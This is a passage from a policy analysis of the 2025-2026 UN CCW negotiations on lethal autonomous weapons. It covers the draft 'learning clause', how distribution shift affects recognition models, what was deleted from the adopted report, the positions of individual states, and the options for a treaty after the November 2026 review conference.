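$$p(\theta, P) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big(f_\theta(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters θ, τ is the score needed for an attack, and $P$ is the mix of civilian vehicles in the place where the drone flies. Suppose that 2 per cent of civilian vehicles on country roads are longer than 6 metres, and that near a bus depot 30 per cent are. The drone flies from one to the other and $p$ rises fifteenfold. No parameter has changed, so the learning clause is satisfied.

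Suppose a second drone learns during its flight and shifts its limit from 6 metres to 5.9. Its error rate on the country roads might rise from 2 per cent to 2.2. The drone has modified itself and may have broken the clause, though hardly anyone on the ground would notice the change. The clause controls changes in θ, but much of the danger comes from changes in $P$.

Anyone who read a rule about length could foresee trouble at the bus depot. A real recognition model has no such readable rule, so its users discover the problem when they test or attack there.

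The wording has other gaps. The draft does not define "mission parameters". If they are the area, the time and the type of target, then the second drone has not changed any of them, since its orders still specify "armoured vehicles" and only what it classifies as an armoured vehicle has changed. The reference to real-time machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to cover this case, but a state could argue the opposite. A state could make a similar argument about "significantly". And "human intervention" might mean an operator clicking "accept" on an untested update, which is the kind of approval that the Lavender officers described.

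A frozen model that engineers retrain every two weeks also passes, because humans make the changes. The December draft covered such retraining elsewhere by calling for a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted the word "significant" removed because it allowed unnecessarily permissive readings.

So the learning clause could be effective only together with other provisions. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate would cover the drone at the bus depot, whatever its software. A predictability requirement would make the engineers look for places like the depot before a commander came across one.

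### How the text changed in 2026

The chair issued a new rolling text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July. The July draft was stronger than December's in one respect, because its paragraph 39(c) required the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC read that paragraph and the ban on unforeseeable effects in paragraph 32 as a single safeguard against indiscriminate weapons. The learning clause had also become broader. Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), described it on 1 September as calling for assurances that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

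The December wording limited autonomous weapons to attacking military objects, which, read plainly, would have kept them from attacking people at all. That limit was already gone from the July draft. The ICRC wanted it back in a narrower form, "military objectives by nature", which covers tanks, warships and military radars but not a civilian building that soldiers happen to be using. It also proposed a separate ban on weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

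The final session began on 31 August. On 3 September the chair presented a revision, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript. He had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He kept the paragraph on predictability but acknowledged that some delegations considered its terms neither agreed concepts in IHL nor commonly understood. Switzerland called the revision a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against more cuts. Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable".

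The group cut much more. The table compares the drafts with the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It relies on descriptions of the report that the chair, the delegations and the ICRC gave a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another unofficial transcript.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
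| Which weapons the text covers | Those that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator | Much the same | Much the same, with a clearer line around targets that people choose |
| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Ban on use | No such ban |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control", with five measures | Human judgement and control, with detailed measures | "Control and human judgment", with fewer measures |
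| Changes to the mission by the system itself | None that are significant without a human | Only a human may make them | No provision |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No mention | Required | No mention |
| Limit to military objects | Yes | No | Apparently no |

The learning clause seems to have stayed in the draft until the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the afternoon of 4 September that it did not read paragraph 36(d) as ruling out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. Türkiye had prepared this statement beforehand, so it may have been looking at an older version. The chair then suspended the meeting until half past seven and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a session run past its deadline. The group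 adopted the report that night, officially still on 4 September. Norway said afterwards that a requirement for humans to authorise material changes to mission and target parameters had not "reached sufficient maturity in time", and France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission among the subjects still missing.

Reports differ on who removed what. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that "certain states, including Russia and the United States", insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought up fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The United States says the group ran out of time on some subjects, including when and how to review modified systems. The chair had moved the paragraphs on human control into an informal meeting on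 the Thursday evening, and UNODA lists no formal session on the Friday morning, so there is little public record of the decisive bargaining. Human Rights Watch had people following the talks and is probably right about the two countries, though it campaigns for a treaty and gives one side's account.

Brazil regretted the removal of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had been in all the earlier versions. But the December draft contains none of these words, so states had already removed them once and restored them. Combining four demands in one paragraph may have made it easier to attack. Testers can measure whether a weapon is predictable, at least in known conditions, but there is no agreed test for whether a large network is explainable. A state willing to accept a requirement for predictability therefore had reasonable grounds to object to one for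 explainability.

The deletions don't make anything lawful that was unlawful before. The elements aren't binding, IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the paragraph on effects largely restated that rule. The deletions do remove the text that applied the rule to this kind of weapon. The adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, and it calls for measures against bias. It also affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But the ICRC found that it mostly recalls general principles and gives little direction to the people who build and use these weapons. For example, the report doesn't specify whether a weapon may adjust its own target profile in flight.

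In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) wrote that the group might fail to agree on the outstanding issues. The group did agree on a report, partly by leaving out several of those issues.

### Defining a weapon by what it can do

The characterisation of autonomous weapons survived much better than the rest. Before the final adoption, without a vote, the chair put on record how to read the characterisation. The test is what a system "is capable of doing", and the group had rejected proposals to consider the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. A drone that can either wait for approval or attack without it is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if its owner promises always to wait for approval.

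The chair also excluded from the characterisation weapons that strike a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, chosen by the people planning the attack. The characterisation covers weapons that are given only a class of targets and select which objects within that class to attack. It would therefore cover a drone searching for any tank, but not Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, which may help explain why the United States praised the result as flexible and clear.

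In 2025, Simmons-Edler and co-authors proposed instead to separate autonomous weapons that use modern AI from older ones, defining the newer group by behaviour that creates new risks, such as poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings. The gun that protects a ship from missiles can pick and hit targets by itself, so the capability test puts it in the same category as a drone with a learned recognition model. A test based on behaviour would separate them, because the gun follows a rule that its crew can read, while the drone may fail in an unfamiliar place such as the bus depot.

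A weapon's capability is fairly stable, and its owner can't escape a capability test by describing the weapon as defensive. But the category is so broad that it includes guns navies will not give up, so no state can accept strict rules for everything in it. Stop Killer Robots supports the broad wording and argues in its comments on the draft that states should leave any narrower definition until they negotiate. A test based on behaviour comes closer to the actual danger, but somebody has to measure that behaviour. Because a model's behaviour changes with the terrain, the weather and the enemy, a government could test its drone on a clear day in the desert and declare that the rules don't apply.

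It makes sense to use capability to decide which weapons the rules cover, and behaviour to decide which of them face the strictest rules. The July draft roughly did this, covering weapons based on what they could do and, through its paragraphs on foreseeable effects and predictability, placing the tightest limits on those with opaque models. The adopted report keeps that scope but drops most of what distinguished a learned model from a simple trigger.

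### What the governments want

Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states had called for negotiations based on the group's text. Seventy of them were CCW parties, or 55 per cent of the 128 parties. In August, a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties. Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties. Most of these governments accepted the weakened report as a starting point and opposed another round of discussion. Austria warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

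Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, that existing law applies fully, and that states should decide for themselves on the "specific forms and methods" of human control. It also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm. That may be true of some weapons, and Arkin has argued for it more carefully, but Russia offered no evidence in its statement.

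Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, objected most strongly to a binding instrument. It said the group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" one. It added that references to control don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, though few supporters of a treaty ask for that. Türkiye also wanted to prevent anyone from using the text to demand source code or training data, which would rule out one of the few ways of checking what a model has learned.

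The United States took a more open tone. It called the report a "collective success" and said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges would be useful because the United States has a detailed directive to share and many states have nothing comparable. They would also let every government keep setting its own limits.

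India asked for "sufficient time" to continue deliberations and warned against the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". It also reminded the others that states face different "security realities", a fair point from a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours and disputed borders with both. China said very little. It supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", without committing itself to anything specific. Israel was ready to continue a "constructive discussion" within the CCW and stressed that the report leaves open what happens to the elements.

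Governments between these camps wanted to negotiate but would settle for less. France said that its preferred mandate could be one for negotiations, but that it would work on any mandate that could reach consensus. Switzerland and Norway were open to combining binding rules with non-binding guidance. That combination would work rather well for weapons that learn, because a short protocol could prohibit attacks whose effects nobody can foresee, and guidance that experts revise every few years could set out how to test a model.

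The ICRC and the campaigners agree on most points. Both want a binding instrument that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, ban those that users can't control or predict, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots would also drop the word "lethal", since a weapon can injure or destroy without killing. The ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous attacks on people would not seriously risk breaking the law, for instance by killing the wounded. It adds that such weapons would spread to police forces and criminals. After repeated talk of renewing the old mandate at the September meeting, the ICRC's delegate declared it "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

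The main disagreement is about whether general law gives enough guidance. Russia is right that existing rules already prohibit a commander from launching an unpredictable weapon into a town. But the treaty's supporters are also right that the phrase "feasible precautions" doesn't specify how many trials a model needs or whether it may keep learning, and that 128 governments will each answer such questions differently or not at all.

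### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. The proposal failed. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference ended with a mandate for the expert group to work out an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form.

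Much of the argument was over which verb to use. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other reports give the verb as "elaborate"; Yeni Şafak relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which works in French, where *élaborer* can mean either. The difference matters less than the new requirement that states produce an instrument, since the old mandate asked only for elements of one. The instrument's legal nature remains undecided, and the group will presumably settle that by consensus too.

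*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate". Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention's existing rules.

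The new group can return to the provisions that its predecessor dropped. France, Norway and Switzerland had said that the missing subjects should remain open for discussion. But the states that objected in September to the learning clause and to predictability can object again in 2028, and the reported mandate does not make that harder.

The ICRC also pointed to a vote in New York in October, when the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that 163 states, about 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members, used it to call for the negotiation of an instrument. That is more than twice the 76 states that had backed negotiations in Geneva. Some of the difference must come from states outside the CCW, and some probably comes from the wording, because "an instrument" need not be a treaty. The Assembly decides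 by vote, so no single government could block the resolution, but it is not binding. The vote shows that most governments want a written instrument, though it does not show how many would sign one.

### A treaty outside the convention

If the two years end in another non-binding text, supporters of a treaty have other options. Panama pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to have a conference convened on a new protocol. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 have asked for negotiations, so there may already be enough support. The conference would probably still decide by consensus, as CCW meetings customarily do, and the same objections would come up there.

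Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would avoid the veto. Canada and other states, disappointed by consensus talks on landmines in 1996, negotiated their own ban within about a year, and more than 160 states eventually joined. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote within a week. States that oppose a treaty or abstain can still join later, as China did seven years after abstaining on the Arms Trade Treaty.

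Singapore made the best case against this route. It told the September meeting that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed out, and that a premature one would not be the gold standard the world needs. Russia called other forums counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also opposed leaving the CCW, because competing processes could deepen the divisions. The landmine ban gives these doubts some support, because it shows that a ban is hardest to keep for the states most likely to need the weapon. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it, and in 2025 five European members that border Russia gave notice that they would leave.

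Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than mines. Anyone can photograph a mine, but a drone that attacks by itself looks the same as one that waits for human approval.

A treaty without the major powers could still be useful if it were narrow. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would not cover the ship's gun or the tank-hunting drone, so a state with a dangerous neighbour would give up less by joining. The treaty could also forbid members to export the banned weapons or supply parts for them. Armenia had asked the expert group to address transfers and the risk that weapons would end up with someone else, but the draft of 3 September addressed neither. Export rules would bind companies in member states even if the buyer had not signed the treaty, but they would do little to control software that a buyer can download.

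If the 70 parties leave now to start a separate process, their opponents can say that they abandoned a mandate they had just agreed to. If they wait until 2028, armed forces will have two more years to buy the weapons and get used to them. In the meantime, the parties could draft the narrow treaty among themselves and submit it to the expert group as their proposal. The treaty would include a learning clause and a rule on foreseeable effects, and would cover frozen models too. The group might find it harder to cut those paragraphs on the last night if it knew that such a text was ready for signature elsewhere.
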